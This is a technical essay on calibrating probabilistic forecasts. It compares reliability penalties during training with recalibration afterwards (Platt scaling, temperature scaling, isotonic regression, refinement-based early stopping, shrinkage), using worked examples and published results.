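Even a perfect forecaster receives a penalty in a finite record because of sampling noise. Over n independent cases, its MCB averages about 0.31/√n, or 0.03 for 100 cases. ACCRUE's original RS averages 0.4/n for the true spreads, or 0.004 for 100 cases, but its minimum possible value is below 0.0001. A flexible network can lower RS to that minimum by making the standardised errors more regular than chance would, which is a form of fitting noise. Bandy and colleagues train on batches of 100, so this could matter if the training code computes RS batch by batch.

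If the family doesn't contain the true distribution, the penalty generally moves the optimum, as Wilks and Wessel and colleagues intend. Their argument then has to rest on what users need, and γ represents how much accuracy those users are willing to give up for reliability.

Some added terms move the optimum even when the forecast family contains the true distribution. Baran and Mihalina (2026), in *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts*, penalise wide distributions instead of unreliable ones. Their loss is the CRPS plus α times the width of the central prediction interval, whose nominal coverage is about 96 per cent for a 51-member ensemble. Both terms are in degrees, so α doesn't depend on units. But the width is never zero at the true distribution, and a narrower forecast always lowers it. If the true distribution is normal and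 α is 0.01, the best forecast under this loss has a standard deviation 13 per cent too small, and its 96 per cent intervals contain about 93 per cent of outcomes, however much data the developer has. Baran and Mihalina defend the penalty on the practical grounds that a network's loss has many local minima, and they hope that favouring narrower distributions will lead training to one with a better central forecast.

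## The case for recalibrating after training

ACCRUE and the miscalibration penalties encourage reliability during training. Other researchers would correct reliability after training, because miscalibration like forecaster A's is easy to fix. Relabelling A's 0.9 as 0.8 and A's 0.1 as 0.2 lowers the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16. B's forecasts are already reliable, so B's score stays at 0.21. B sorts the occasions poorly, and relabelling cannot correct that.

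In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, first issued in January 2025 and revised in December 2026, Berta and colleagues turn this asymmetry into a method. They start by proving that refinement error is the expected score after the best possible relabelling. For a forecast f, an outcome Y and any proper score S,

$$\text{refinement error}(f)=\min_g\;\mathbb{E}\,S\bigl(g(f),Y\bigr),$$

where g ranges over all relabellings.

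It follows that no relabelling can lower the refinement error. Relabelling the forecasts twice amounts to relabelling the originals once, so it can't do better than the best single relabelling. A relabelling that keeps different forecasts different can be undone, so it leaves the refinement error unchanged, but one that merges different forecasts can raise it. A developer therefore has to reduce refinement error during training but can correct unreliability afterwards.

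A developer who compares models before recalibrating them may discard the better one. On the logarithmic score, where lower is better, the version of A that outputs 0.99 and 0.01 comes last before relabelling but scores 0.50 afterwards, ahead of B's 0.61.

### Relabelling yes/no forecasts

Recalibration methods differ mainly in how freely they let the relabelling bend. John Platt devised Platt scaling in 1999 for support vector machines, classifiers whose raw output isn't a probability. For probabilities, it works best on the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which are zero for an even chance. The new forecast is

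$$q=\sigma\!\left(a\log\frac{p}{1-p}+b\right),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where σ turns log-odds back into a probability. The developer leaves the model alone and chooses a and b to get the best logarithmic score on held-out cases. A value of a below 1 pulls forecasts towards 0.5, and b shifts them all in one direction.

Temperature scaling drops b and writes a as 1/T, so its only parameter is the temperature T. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found it surprisingly effective on most of the image and document datasets tested. Temperature scaling corrects forecaster A exactly. The log-odds of 0.9 are 2.20, and dividing by T = 1.585 gives 1.39, the log-odds of 0.8. The same T turns 0.1 into 0.2. With more than two classes, the method divides every log probability by T and rescales the resulting probabilities to sum to 1, so the most probable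 class stays the same.

Temperature scaling leaves a forecast of 0.5 unchanged and can't lower a forecast of 0.6 below 0.5, so it can't correct a forecaster who overstates the chance of rain across the board. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) reports that temperature scaling didn't correct tree-based models trained with class weights on a standard dataset about customers leaving a telecoms company. Isotonic regression was the best method for four of the five models. The paper attributes the failure to the models' two-peaked forecasts. Another likely reason is that class weights shift the log-odds in one direction, and temperature scaling has no equivalent of Platt's b to undo that shift.

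Isotonic regression, which Dimitriadis and colleagues used to draw reliability diagrams, can also supply the new labels. The usual algorithm, pool adjacent violators, sorts the held-out cases by forecast and gives each its own outcome as a label. Wherever a label is lower than the one before it, the algorithm merges the two groups and gives them their average, and it repeats this until no label falls. Here is an example with eight cases:

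| Forecast | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| New label | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |

The event happened when the forecast was 0.3 but not when it was 0.4, so those two cases share the label 0.5. It happened at 0.7 but not at 0.8, so those two outcomes also average 0.5. That is lower than the 1 at 0.6, so the cases at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 all get the label 0.67, their average. The Brier score on these eight cases falls from 0.20 to 0.146.

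### Remapping a whole distribution

In *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018) recalibrate forecasts of continuous quantities by relabelling their cumulative probabilities. They compute the PIT value of each past forecast and define R(p), for every level p, as the share of PIT values that are at most p. They then smooth R with isotonic regression and replace each new forecast F(y) with R(F(y)).

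In their example, only 80 of 100 outcomes fall below the forecasts' 95 per cent points. The method therefore relabels that point as the 80 per cent point, and the new 95 per cent point lies further out. Normal forecasts with half the correct standard deviation would produce almost exactly this pattern, and the remapping would double their spread.

Kuleshov and colleagues describe this as somewhat the opposite of the rule of maximising sharpness subject to calibration, since they take a finished model and maximise its calibration. They tested the method on eight public datasets of 194 to 8,192 cases and measured unreliability by the squared gaps between p and R(p). For a neural network, this error fell on all eight datasets, from 0.205 to 0.017 on one of them. For Bayesian linear regression, it fell on six and rose slightly on two (from 0.053 to 0.057 and from 0.073 to 0.083). They fitted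 the map on the training data, without a separate calibration set, and saw no significant overfitting.

They also simulated a grocer who orders perishable stock using demand forecasts. Profits were $61,690 with the recalibrated model and $60,894 with the better of two rival methods, a gain of 1.3 per cent. The comparison doesn't include the same model without recalibration, so it can't show how much of the gain recalibration caused.

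### Choosing when to stop training

A neural network trains in epochs, each a full pass through the training data. Developers usually score the model on a held-out validation set after every epoch and keep the version with the best score, a practice called early stopping. The validation score is the sum of refinement error and unreliability, which may reach their lowest points at different epochs.

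Networks often learn to separate the training cases almost perfectly, and can then improve their training score only by becoming more confident. On new cases they become overconfident, even as they keep getting better at telling the classes apart. Guo and colleagues saw this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The logarithmic score on test images got worse late in training, while the share misclassified fell from 29 to 27 per cent.

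Suppose a network goes through these three stages:

| Epoch | Unreliability | Refinement error | Validation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 40 | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| 80 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.43 |

Ordinary early stopping keeps epoch 40, which is not the best epoch for either component. Perfect recalibration would then bring the score to 0.36, compared with 0.33 if the developer had kept epoch 80.

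To find the better epoch in practice, Berta and colleagues fit a recalibration map on the validation set after every epoch. The score after recalibration estimates the refinement error, and the improvement in score estimates the unreliability. They can't search over all possible relabellings, because a map that gave every validation case its own label would score perfectly. For neural networks they recommend temperature scaling, whose single parameter is hard to overfit. They fit and score it on the same validation cases, since five-fold cross-validation worked no better. The estimate of refinement error includes any unreliability that temperature scaling can't correct.

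In the "refine, then calibrate" approach, training still optimises the network's weights for the ordinary logarithmic score. Refinement is used only to choose the epoch and settings such as the learning rate.

### What stopping on refinement gained

Berta and colleagues trained two image networks, ResNet-18 and WideResNet, for 300 epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), holding out 10 per cent of the training images for validation. They repeated each combination of network and dataset ten times and, whichever epoch they kept, applied temperature scaling at the end. The table gives the average logarithmic score on test images for four ways of choosing the epoch. Lower scores are better.

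| Network and dataset | Logarithmic score | Brier score | Share of correct labels | Refinement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 1.014 | 1.001 | 0.983 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.118 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.121 | 0.122 | 0.120 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.803 | 0.791 | 0.771 |
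| WideResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.110 | 0.112 | 0.109 |

On CIFAR-100, stopping on refinement error beat stopping on the logarithmic score by about 3 per cent, well outside the variation between runs. The Brier score barely improved, from 0.367 to 0.366 for ResNet-18 and from 0.300 to 0.298 for WideResNet. Stopping on refinement error made almost no difference on SVHN. On CIFAR-10, stopping on the Brier score did about as well, and it doesn't require a new map after every epoch.

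They also tested boosted decision trees (XGBoost), a simple neural network and a more advanced one called RealMLP on 196 tabular datasets. For each dataset they averaged over five random splits, trying 30 random settings on each split and choosing the best on the validation data. On most of the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 cases, temperature scaling helped, and so did choosing the epoch and settings by refinement error. Choosing them by the share of correct labels often led to a poor logarithmic score even after temperature scaling. Results on smaller datasets were noisy, and the advantage became clear only with about 1,600 validation cases.

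### The same conflict in logistic regression

Berta and colleagues also show that the conflict doesn't depend on deep networks. They analyse logistic regression with two equally common classes, whose inputs are normally distributed around opposite centres with the same covariance. The forecast is σ(w·x), where x is the input and w a vector of weights. The refinement error depends only on the direction of w. The length of w sets the forecasts' confidence, and exactly one length makes them reliable. Temperature scaling changes only the length, so in this model it can remove all the unreliability without affecting refinement.

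Developers usually add a penalty of λ/2 times the squared length of w to prevent overfitting. Changing λ changes both the direction of w and its length, and the λ that gives the best direction needn't give the right length. In one example, where the best possible classifier is wrong 10 per cent of the time and there are half as many input variables as training cases, the theory predicts that choosing λ on refinement error instead of the logarithmic score lowers the final logarithmic score by 2 per cent. Fits to 2,000 simulated cases closely matched the theoretical curves. In other settings, the predicted gain reached 25 per cent.

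Stopping when refinement is best can mean training for more or less time than ordinary early stopping. When most variables were about equally informative, reliability usually peaked at stronger regularisation than refinement did, which corresponds to earlier stopping. Refinement peaked before reliability when a few good variables were hidden among many poor ones, so ordinary early stopping would continue too long.

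In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) prove that the expected logarithmic score grows without limit if training runs to convergence, because the weights keep growing. Stopping early gives well-calibrated forecasts. Rescaling the weights after training can change only their length, so it can't repair a direction that has become worse.

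### Held-out data and rare events

Recalibration needs cases that the model hasn't trained on, and few of these will include a rare event. If an event happens on 1 per cent of occasions, 1,600 validation cases contain about 16 events, give or take 4. Even the estimate of the overall frequency is then uncertain by a quarter, and it is harder still to estimate how the frequency varies with the forecast.

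Remapping distributions has a similar problem in the tails. R reaches 1 at the highest PIT value in the calibration set, so the remapped forecast gives no probability to anything beyond that point. With 99 past cases, a reliable forecaster's next outcome has a 1 in 100 chance of landing there. A forecast that rules out such outcomes is unacceptable to someone who needs good forecasts of floods.

Developers can reuse data for recalibration instead of setting aside more. Guo and colleagues note that the calibration set can be the one already held out for tuning. Kuleshov and colleagues suggest dividing the data into K parts, training K models that each leave out a different part, recalibrating each model on the part it left out, and averaging their forecasts. A reliability penalty also has to learn from the same few events. If it is computed on the training data, an overfitted model may already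 look reliable there. Whether recalibration works better than a penalty such as ACCRUE's still has to be tested in experiments.

Reusing data doesn't help a developer who has no outcomes from the setting where the model will be used. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applies Platt scaling to the probabilities of several language models. The scaling lowered the Brier scores of four models that hadn't been trained for the task by 0.077 to 0.102, and those of three trained models by at most 0.007. After recalibration, one of the trained models still had a lower Brier score than Claude Opus 5 (0.171 against 0.200), so recalibration couldn't replace training. But fitting the scaling required labelled cases from each subject area, so the paper treats it as a measure of what recalibration could achieve, not as a practical method. A fitted recalibration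 can also go out of date, for instance when a weather service upgrades its model.

### Maps that worsen the score

The isotonic example shows how recalibrating on a small sample can make forecasts worse. If the eight original forecasts had been exactly right, their expected Brier score on new cases would be 0.175, while the recalibrated forecasts would score 0.192. About 0.013 of the increase is unreliability that the map introduced. The other 0.004 is extra refinement error, because the map merges 0.3 with 0.4 and 0.6 with 0.8.

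In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) measured how often recalibration after training matters across nearly 2,000 experiments. They judge each recalibration map by how much it changes a proper score on test data. Since no map can lower refinement error, any improvement in the expected score must come from better reliability. The score also penalises maps that merge too many forecasts.

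In 832 yes/no experiments with older types of tabular model, isotonic regression improved the Brier score by 0.0023 on average but worsened the logarithmic score by 0.16, because it can assign probabilities of 0 and 1. Sorting forecasts into ten bins with equal numbers of forecasts and giving each bin a single new probability worsened the Brier score by 0.0044. It also reduced the binned calibration error more than any other method, so a developer who looked only at that measure would have picked the worst method.

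Platt scaling on the log-odds and two similar three-parameter methods performed best across the yes/no benchmarks. Flexible maps did well only with suitable regularisation, such as a penalty on the curvature of a smooth curve. The leading methods improved the Brier score by more than 0.03 on 13 image experiments, but the best average gain on the older tabular models was only 0.0036, with a margin of error that included zero. A developer with a small calibration set and a model that is already nearly reliable may do best not to recalibrate.

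### One map for all conditions

A single recalibration map takes only the forecast as input, so it can't correct errors that cancel between conditions. Suppose a forecaster says 0.7 in both winter and summer, and the event happens 60 per cent of the time in winter and 80 per cent in summer. If the seasons are equally common, 0.7 is reliable overall and every sensible map leaves it unchanged, even though it is too high in winter and too low in summer.

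Remapping PIT values can leave even more errors uncorrected. It would not change the earlier forecasts that were too narrow on volatile days and too wide on calm ones, because their PIT values were already uniform. In a test on a program that locates objects in images, *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (2019) replaced the program's uncertainty estimates with random ones, unrelated to the real errors. The method of Kuleshov and colleagues still calibrated them almost perfectly. The paper concludes that this definition of calibration is uninformative.

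One remedy is to fit a separate map for each condition, and *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) extends temperature scaling to several domains. But separate maps divide the calibration data, so each is fitted to even fewer rare events.

Supporters of recalibration have a better answer for the seasonal example. Treating winter and summer alike raises the forecaster's Brier score from 0.20 to 0.21, and the extra 0.01 is refinement error, which they want training to reduce. A model that has the season as an input and can use it should learn to forecast 0.6 in one season and 0.8 in the other. A misspecified model may be unable to learn this however long it trains, and its developer then has to find enough data to fit a separate recalibration map for each season or accept the error.

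## When accuracy and reliability conflict, and why a reliability term can act as a regulariser

A forecaster who knows the true probabilities faces no trade-off between accuracy and reliability, because those probabilities are reliable and have the best expected score under every proper scoring rule. Błasiok and colleagues therefore describe accuracy and calibration as complementary but not necessarily conflicting. An unreliable forecaster can also improve both by replacing each forecast probability with the frequency at which the event occurs when that forecast is given.

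Accuracy and reliability conflict only when something prevents this improvement. The model family may not contain the relabelled forecasts, so training can only reach a compromise. Or the model may have fitted noise in its training data, in which case its training score doesn't show that the forecasts need correcting. A reliability term can help with both problems, but in different ways.

### The penalty as a change of weights

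Murphy's decomposition makes the Brier score B equal to reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Adding λ times the reliability term gives

$$B+\lambda\,\text{REL}=(1+\lambda)\,\text{REL}-\text{RES}+\text{UNC}.$$

The penalty only changes the weight of the reliability term that the score already contains, and λ = 1 has the same effect as halving the weight of resolution. Bröcker's general decomposition gives the same identity for any proper score, as long as the penalty is that score's own reliability term. The penalties in ACCRUE and in the work of Wessel and colleagues are weaker because they pool the PIT values of all occasions, so the identity is only a rough guide for them.

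Whatever the penalty measures, making it heavier can't improve the average score on the data used for fitting. Suppose model M is best at weight λ and model M′ is best at a larger weight λ′. Then

$$B(M)+\lambda R(M)\le B(M')+\lambda R(M'),\qquad B(M')+\lambda' R(M')\le B(M)+\lambda' R(M),$$

where R is the penalty. Adding the two inequalities gives R(M′) ≤ R(M), and the first one then gives B(M′) ≥ B(M). The heavier penalty buys reliability with accuracy or changes nothing. If a reliability term makes a model more accurate, the improvement must appear on data other than the data used for fitting.

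The penalty has no effect if the family contains every relabelling of its members. Błasiok and colleagues give decision trees as an example. A decision tree sorts cases into groups, called leaves, and gives each leaf a probability, so changing those probabilities relabels the forecasts. Minimising squared error on the training data sets each leaf's probability to the frequency of the event in that leaf, so the reliability term on that data is already zero.

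### A logistic curve that cannot bend enough

Logistic regression lacks this freedom. Błasiok and colleagues quote the claim in the user guide of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, that logistic regression is well calibrated by default because it directly optimises the logarithmic score. They refute it with an example that has a single input x. The event happens in half of all cases, and x is spread evenly between −1 and 3 when it happens and between −3 and 1 when it doesn't. The event therefore never happens when x is below −1, always happens when x is above 1, and happens half the time in between.

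Logistic regression has to approximate these three steps with a smooth curve, σ(ax + b). The logarithmic score is best at b = 0 and a ≈ 1.45. With these values, the forecasts rise from 0.19 to 0.81 as x goes from −1 to 1, although the true probability stays at 0.5. The event happens half the time when the model forecasts 0.7 and always when it forecasts 0.9.

| Forecast | Logarithmic score | Part due to unreliability |
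|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Best logistic curve | 0.424 | 0.078 |
| True probabilities | 0.347 | 0 |

The constant forecast is the only reliable forecast the model can produce, and it is much less accurate than the logistic curve. More data would not remove this conflict between accuracy and reliability.

Any logistic curve with a nonzero slope gives each x its own forecast, so all such curves have the same resolution and differ only in reliability. The one with the best score is therefore already the most reliable. By the reweighting identity, raising the weight λ on the reliability penalty changes nothing until λ reaches about 3.5. The optimum then jumps to the constant forecast of 0.5, so no value of λ gives a curve that is more reliable and still informative.

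Recalibrating with isotonic regression does much better in this example. With enough data, it would turn the curve into the correct three steps and lower the score to 0.347. Platt scaling would not improve the score, because applying a logistic function to the model's log-odds gives another logistic curve, and the model already has the best one.

### A mixture of two flawed forecasts

In other families the penalty moves the fit gradually. Wessel and colleagues simulated 100,000 outcomes, each normally distributed with variance 1 around a known mean μ between −3 and 3. Their model could only mix two flawed forecasts. The first, a version of the unfocused forecaster from the section on reliability first, has a flat PIT histogram. The second has the correct shape above μ but twice the correct spread below it. Since μ never exceeds 3, the second forecast is exactly right about outcomes above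 3.23, roughly the top 5 per cent.

| Forecast | Logarithmic score | Flat PIT histogram | Reliable above 3.23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best mixture, 72% first and 28% second | 1.52 | No | No |
| First alone | 1.53 | Yes | No |
| Second alone | 1.58 | No | Yes |

The mixture with the best logarithmic score is unreliable in both respects. When Wessel and colleagues penalised miscalibration over all outcomes, the weight on the first forecast rose towards 1 as the penalty grew. The weight fell towards 0 when they instead penalised miscalibration above 3.23, and fell more slowly towards 0 when they added a version of the logarithmic score that emphasises outcomes above that threshold.

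Flattening the histogram worsens the score by only 0.01 here, but a flat histogram is a weak kind of reliability, as the unfocused forecaster showed. The penalty can't produce both kinds of reliability, because no mixture has both. The true distribution has both and would score 1.42, so a better family would improve the score by ten times the 0.01 lost by flattening the histogram.

### Spreads that make up for other faults

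When a model can't correct one fault, training often adjusts the spread to compensate, as in weather ensembles with an uncorrected bias. *Understanding the link between ensemble mean error variance, spread-error ratio, mean error* (Leutbecher and Haiden, 2020) derives a formula for the expected CRPS when forecasts and errors are normal and the bias and spread are constant. If the ensemble mean is biased by as much as the standard deviation of its error, the formula gives the best CRPS when the spread is 1.47 times that standard deviation. If a user then subtracts the bias, the forecasts are far too wide, and their 90 per cent intervals contain 98 per cent of outcomes.

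A bias of that size is plausible. Leutbecher and Haiden, in *A new tool to understand changes in ensemble forecast skill*, describe one for tropical temperatures high in the atmosphere, at the 250 hectopascal level. They recommend that the European Centre judge its ensembles on the CRPS of both the raw and the bias-corrected forecasts. Scoring the bias-corrected forecasts removes the conflict without adding a penalty.

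A wrong distribution shape has a similar effect, and different proper scores then lead to different spreads. In the example of volatile and calm days from the section on reliability, outcomes have a standard deviation of 4 on half of all days and 1 on the others. A model that must use one normal distribution for every day gets a standard deviation of 2.92 if it minimises the logarithmic score and 2.29 if it minimises the CRPS, because the logarithmic score penalises the large errors on volatile days more heavily. Neither spread is right on any day, and the 90 per cent intervals contain 88 and 83 per cent of outcomes respectively.

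Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2018), in *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models*, found the same disagreement in temperature forecasts for eleven sites in central Europe. They corrected the European Centre's ensemble with normal distributions, fitting each correction both by minimising the CRPS and by maximum likelihood, which is the same as minimising the logarithmic score. At an Alpine site, the CRPS fit was sharper at every lead time. At some lead times, its 90 per cent intervals contained too few outcomes and the likelihood fit's contained too many.

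When Gebetsberger and colleagues replaced the normal distribution with Student's t, which can have heavier tails, the CRPS and maximum-likelihood fits became almost identical and their PIT histograms nearly flat. Over 311 combinations of site and lead time, Student's t improved the CRPS in 80 per cent of the CRPS fits and 86 per cent of the likelihood fits. A simulation confirmed that the wrong distribution had caused the problem. When they fitted normal distributions to heavier-tailed data, the PIT histogram kept its W shape even with 50,000 cases. With the correct distribution, both methods recovered the true coefficients, and maximum likelihood was slightly more precise. A developer can therefore fit a model both ways and treat a clear difference as a warning that the distribution is wrong.

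The likelihood and CRPS fits can differ because of a small training sample as well as the shape of the distribution. In *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues compared the two on temperature forecasts for the Pacific Northwest, refitting each model on the most recent 40 days of data. Intervals that should have contained 66.7 per cent of outcomes contained 72.7 per cent under the likelihood fit and 68.6 per cent under the CRPS fit. The CRPS fit also had a slightly better logarithmic score on the test data (2.487 against 2.490). The likelihood fit minimises the logarithmic score on the training data, so with a large enough sample from the same conditions, no other member of the same family could beat it on that score. With only 40 days of data, another member can do better, because a few large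 errors in the training period may widen the likelihood fit's spread more than later outcomes justify.

### Spreads chosen with hindsight

Camporeale and Carè argue that there is a more basic conflict, which would exist even if the forecast used the right family of distributions. Their argument rests on choosing each spread to minimise the CRPS for an error that is already known, which puts every PIT value near 0.2 or 0.8.

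A forecaster has to choose the spread before seeing the error, however. Suppose the errors are normal with mean zero and standard deviation s. The CRPS equals the average distance between the outcome and a random draw from the forecast, minus half the average distance between two such draws. The outcome and a draw differ by a normal amount with variance s² + σ², and two draws differ by one with variance 2σ². The average size of a normal quantity with mean zero is its standard deviation times √(2/π), so the expected CRPS is

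$$C(\sigma)=\frac{1}{\sqrt\pi}\Bigl[\sqrt{2(s^2+\sigma^2)}-\sigma\Bigr].$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $2\sigma=\sqrt{2(s^2+\sigma^2)}$, so σ = s. At that spread the forecast is the true distribution and the PIT values are uniform. If the spread of the errors depends on the inputs, the same calculation applies for each input. The forecast with the best expected CRPS is therefore also perfectly reliable, provided that the network can represent the true spread.

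The conflict that Camporeale and Carè describe thus arises from fitting past errors one by one. When σ = s, the expected CRPS is 0.564s. If each spread were fitted to its own error, the average would be 0.475s, or 16 per cent lower. A model can achieve this gain only on its training data, by fitting noise, and not on new cases. A term that opposes such fitting therefore acts as a regulariser in the ordinary sense.

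Camporeale and Carè also warn that recalibration methods can make forecasts less accurate. Recalibration can worsen the score on past errors, but it worsens accuracy on new cases only if it is done poorly or based on too few data.

### The trace of an overfitted spread

Real networks don't give every case its own spread, but a flexible one may let a spread depend on very few cases. Suppose it fits each spread by maximum likelihood to just two errors, both from the same normal distribution with a known mean of zero. The fitted spread is the root mean square of the pair, so neither error can exceed √2 times it. The coverage of the forecasts then looks like this:

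| Interval | Coverage in training | Coverage on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32% | 43% |
| 90% | 100% | 76% |

The 90 per cent intervals look too wide on the training data but are much too narrow on new cases. Narrowing all the spreads to correct the 90 per cent coverage on the training data would therefore make the new forecasts worse. A developer could still detect the overfitting from the full distribution of training PIT values, which all lie between 0.08 and 0.92, with too many near those limits. No single rescaling of the spreads could make these values uniform.

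A term that scores the whole PIT distribution, such as the reliability score in ACCRUE, can therefore penalise miscalibration even in the training data. The model can reduce this penalty by giving more cases the same spread. The spread then varies more smoothly with the inputs and follows individual errors less closely, which is what a regulariser should achieve.

Milder overfitting is harder to detect in this way. If ten errors determine each spread, 90 per cent intervals contain 90 per cent of the training outcomes and 87 per cent of new ones, so the training coverage at that level does not reveal the overfitting. A very flexible network can also make the training PIT values artificially even, which makes its overfitting harder to see. Camporeale and Carè mention the option of choosing the weight to keep the reliability score within the limits expected for the size of the dataset. This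 would at least remove the reward for PIT values that are more even than expected by chance.

### How little the score notices a wrong spread

The formula for the expected CRPS also shows why developers may want to check reliability separately. The forecasts in the table below are all normal with the correct mean, and only their spread is wrong.

| Spread ÷ true spread | Increase in CRPS | Increase in logarithmic score | Coverage of 90% intervals |
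|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.1% | 0.81 | 59% |
| 0.8 | 1.1% | 0.06 | 81% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| 1.25 | 1.4% | 0.04 | 96% |
| 2 | 16.2% | 0.32 | 99.9% |

A spread that is 20 per cent too small raises the CRPS by only 1.1 per cent, yet outcomes fall outside the 90 per cent intervals almost twice as often as they should. The CRPS is so flat near its minimum that sampling noise can easily hide an error of this size. The increase in CRPS over correct forecasts of the same outcomes would typically take about 230 independent cases to reach two standard errors, while the shortfall in coverage would take about 80.

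The flatness of the CRPS around the correct ensemble spread matters most when a change to a model improves accuracy but worsens reliability. If a change to a weather model reduced the error of the ensemble mean by 2 per cent but left the spread 20 per cent too small, the CRPS would improve by about 0.9 per cent. A developer guided by the CRPS would accept the change, but someone who relies on the 90 per cent intervals might not. Leutbecher and Haiden also note that the CRPS appears rather insensitive to day-to-day variations in ensemble spread, which indicate whether today's forecast deserves more trust than yesterday's.

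The table also shows that a forecast with half the correct spread scores better than one with double under the CRPS, but worse under the logarithmic score. In *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) proved that the CRPS penalises doubling the spread more than halving it for every family of distributions that differ only in scale. The logarithmic score penalises halving more for normal distributions and most of the other scale families they examined, but not all of them. They saw the same tendencies in forecasts of Covid-19 deaths, where the forecasts and outcomes had differently shaped distributions.

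Unless the model can match the true distribution, the choice of score already biases its forecasts towards overconfidence or underconfidence. A reliability term can counteract this bias.

### Shrinkage: the squared-error case

Overfitting affects the central forecast as well as the spread, and the effect is easiest to calculate for squared error. Suppose a linear regression has 50 coefficients and 100 training cases. Each outcome is the sum of a signal and unpredictable noise, both with variance 1. The inputs determine the signal, and the regression can represent it. The regression can't separate the signal from the noise perfectly, so each forecast is the signal plus some estimation noise. For least squares, the average variance of the estimation noise is the variance of the outcome noise times the number of coefficients divided by the number of cases, which is 1 × 50/100 = 0.5.

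Now let new outcomes occur at the same inputs. The forecast misses each of them by its own estimation noise and by the new outcome noise, so the mean squared error is 0.5 + 1 = 1.50. The forecasts have a variance of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, but only the signal is related to the new outcomes, so their covariance with the outcomes is 1. The calibration slope, which is the slope of the best straight line through a plot of outcomes against forecasts, is therefore

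$$\frac{1}{1+0.5}=\frac23 .$$

When the model forecasts 3 units above the mean, the outcome is on average only 2 units above it. High forecasts are too high and low forecasts are too low. Multiplying every deviation from the mean by 2/3 corrects this and leaves a mean squared error of

$$\Bigl(\tfrac13\Bigr)^2\cdot1+\Bigl(\tfrac23\Bigr)^2\cdot0.5+1=1.33 .$$

The first term is the signal lost by shrinking, the second is the remaining estimation noise, and the third is the outcome noise. The reduction of 0.17 equals the unreliability of the original forecasts, $(1/3)^2\times1.5$. Statisticians call this correction shrinkage and normally recommend it to remedy overfitting. It also recalibrates the forecasts, which here makes them both more reliable and more accurate.

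The training data give no sign that the correction is needed:

| | Training outcomes | New outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error before shrinkage | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.67 |
| Mean squared error after multiplying by 2/3 | 0.67 | 1.33 |

Least squares with an intercept always has a slope of 1 on its own training data. If it didn't, rescaling the forecasts would reduce the training error, which least squares has already minimised. Penalising deviations of the training slope from 1 therefore leaves the regression unchanged, however heavy the penalty. Developers who want to regularise the central forecast this way have to measure the slope on held-out data.

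### A reliability term on held-out data

Suppose the developer multiplies the forecasts' deviations from the mean by a factor c. The objective is the training error plus λ times the unreliability on a held-out set, which is large enough to measure it exactly. In the example this is

$$0.5+1.5\,(1-c)^2+\lambda\cdot1.5\,\Bigl(c-\tfrac23\Bigr)^2,$$

and its minimum is at

$$c=\frac{1+\tfrac23\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

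With λ = 0 there is no shrinkage, and the mean squared error on new outcomes is 1.50. At λ = 1 the shrinkage factor c is 0.83 and the error falls to 1.375. At λ = 4, c is 0.73 and the error is 1.34. As λ grows, c approaches 2/3 and the error approaches 1.33.

An ordinary regulariser penalises large coefficients instead. Adding μ times 1.5c² to the training error gives c = 1/(1 + μ), which equals the correct value of 2/3 when μ = 0.5. At μ = 2, c falls to 1/3 and the error on new outcomes is 1.50, the same as with no penalty. The developer has to find the right weight because this penalty always pulls c towards zero. The held-out reliability term pulls c towards its correct value, and in this idealised case giving it too much weight does no harm.

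In this example, a very heavy held-out term has the same effect as recalibrating the finished model, so training with it has no advantage over shrinking the forecasts afterwards. It also can't reduce the error below 1.33, because rescaling doesn't change the refinement error. In a real regression, a penalty on the coefficients might reduce the refinement error, since it can shrink poorly estimated coefficients more than well-estimated ones. A reliability term can do more than recalibration only if it influences what the model learns, not just the size of its forecasts.

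The same gap between training and held-out reliability appears in decision trees. Suppose each leaf of a tree holds four training cases, and the event has a true probability of 0.3 in every leaf. Each leaf's forecast is the frequency of the event among its four cases, so the training reliability term is zero. On new cases, the reliability term is 0.3 × 0.7/4, or about 0.05, because the leaf frequencies differ from the true probability by chance. The expected Brier score is 0.16 in training and 0.26 on new cases, while a constant forecast of 0.3 would score 0.21 on both.

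### Estimating how much to shrink

In practice nobody knows that the right factor is 2/3. Medical statisticians have studied how to estimate it for the logistic regressions they use to predict a patient's risk. There the calibration slope relates the outcomes to the forecast's log-odds, and a slope below 1 on new patients again means that the forecasts are too extreme. *Clinical and Echocardiographic Determinants of Moderate Heart Failure in Children* reports a slope of 1.005 on the children used to fit its model, 0.896 after a bootstrap correction for overfitting, and 0.846 when each child's forecast came from a model fitted to all the others. The Brier score rose from 0.188 to 0.201 in that last test.

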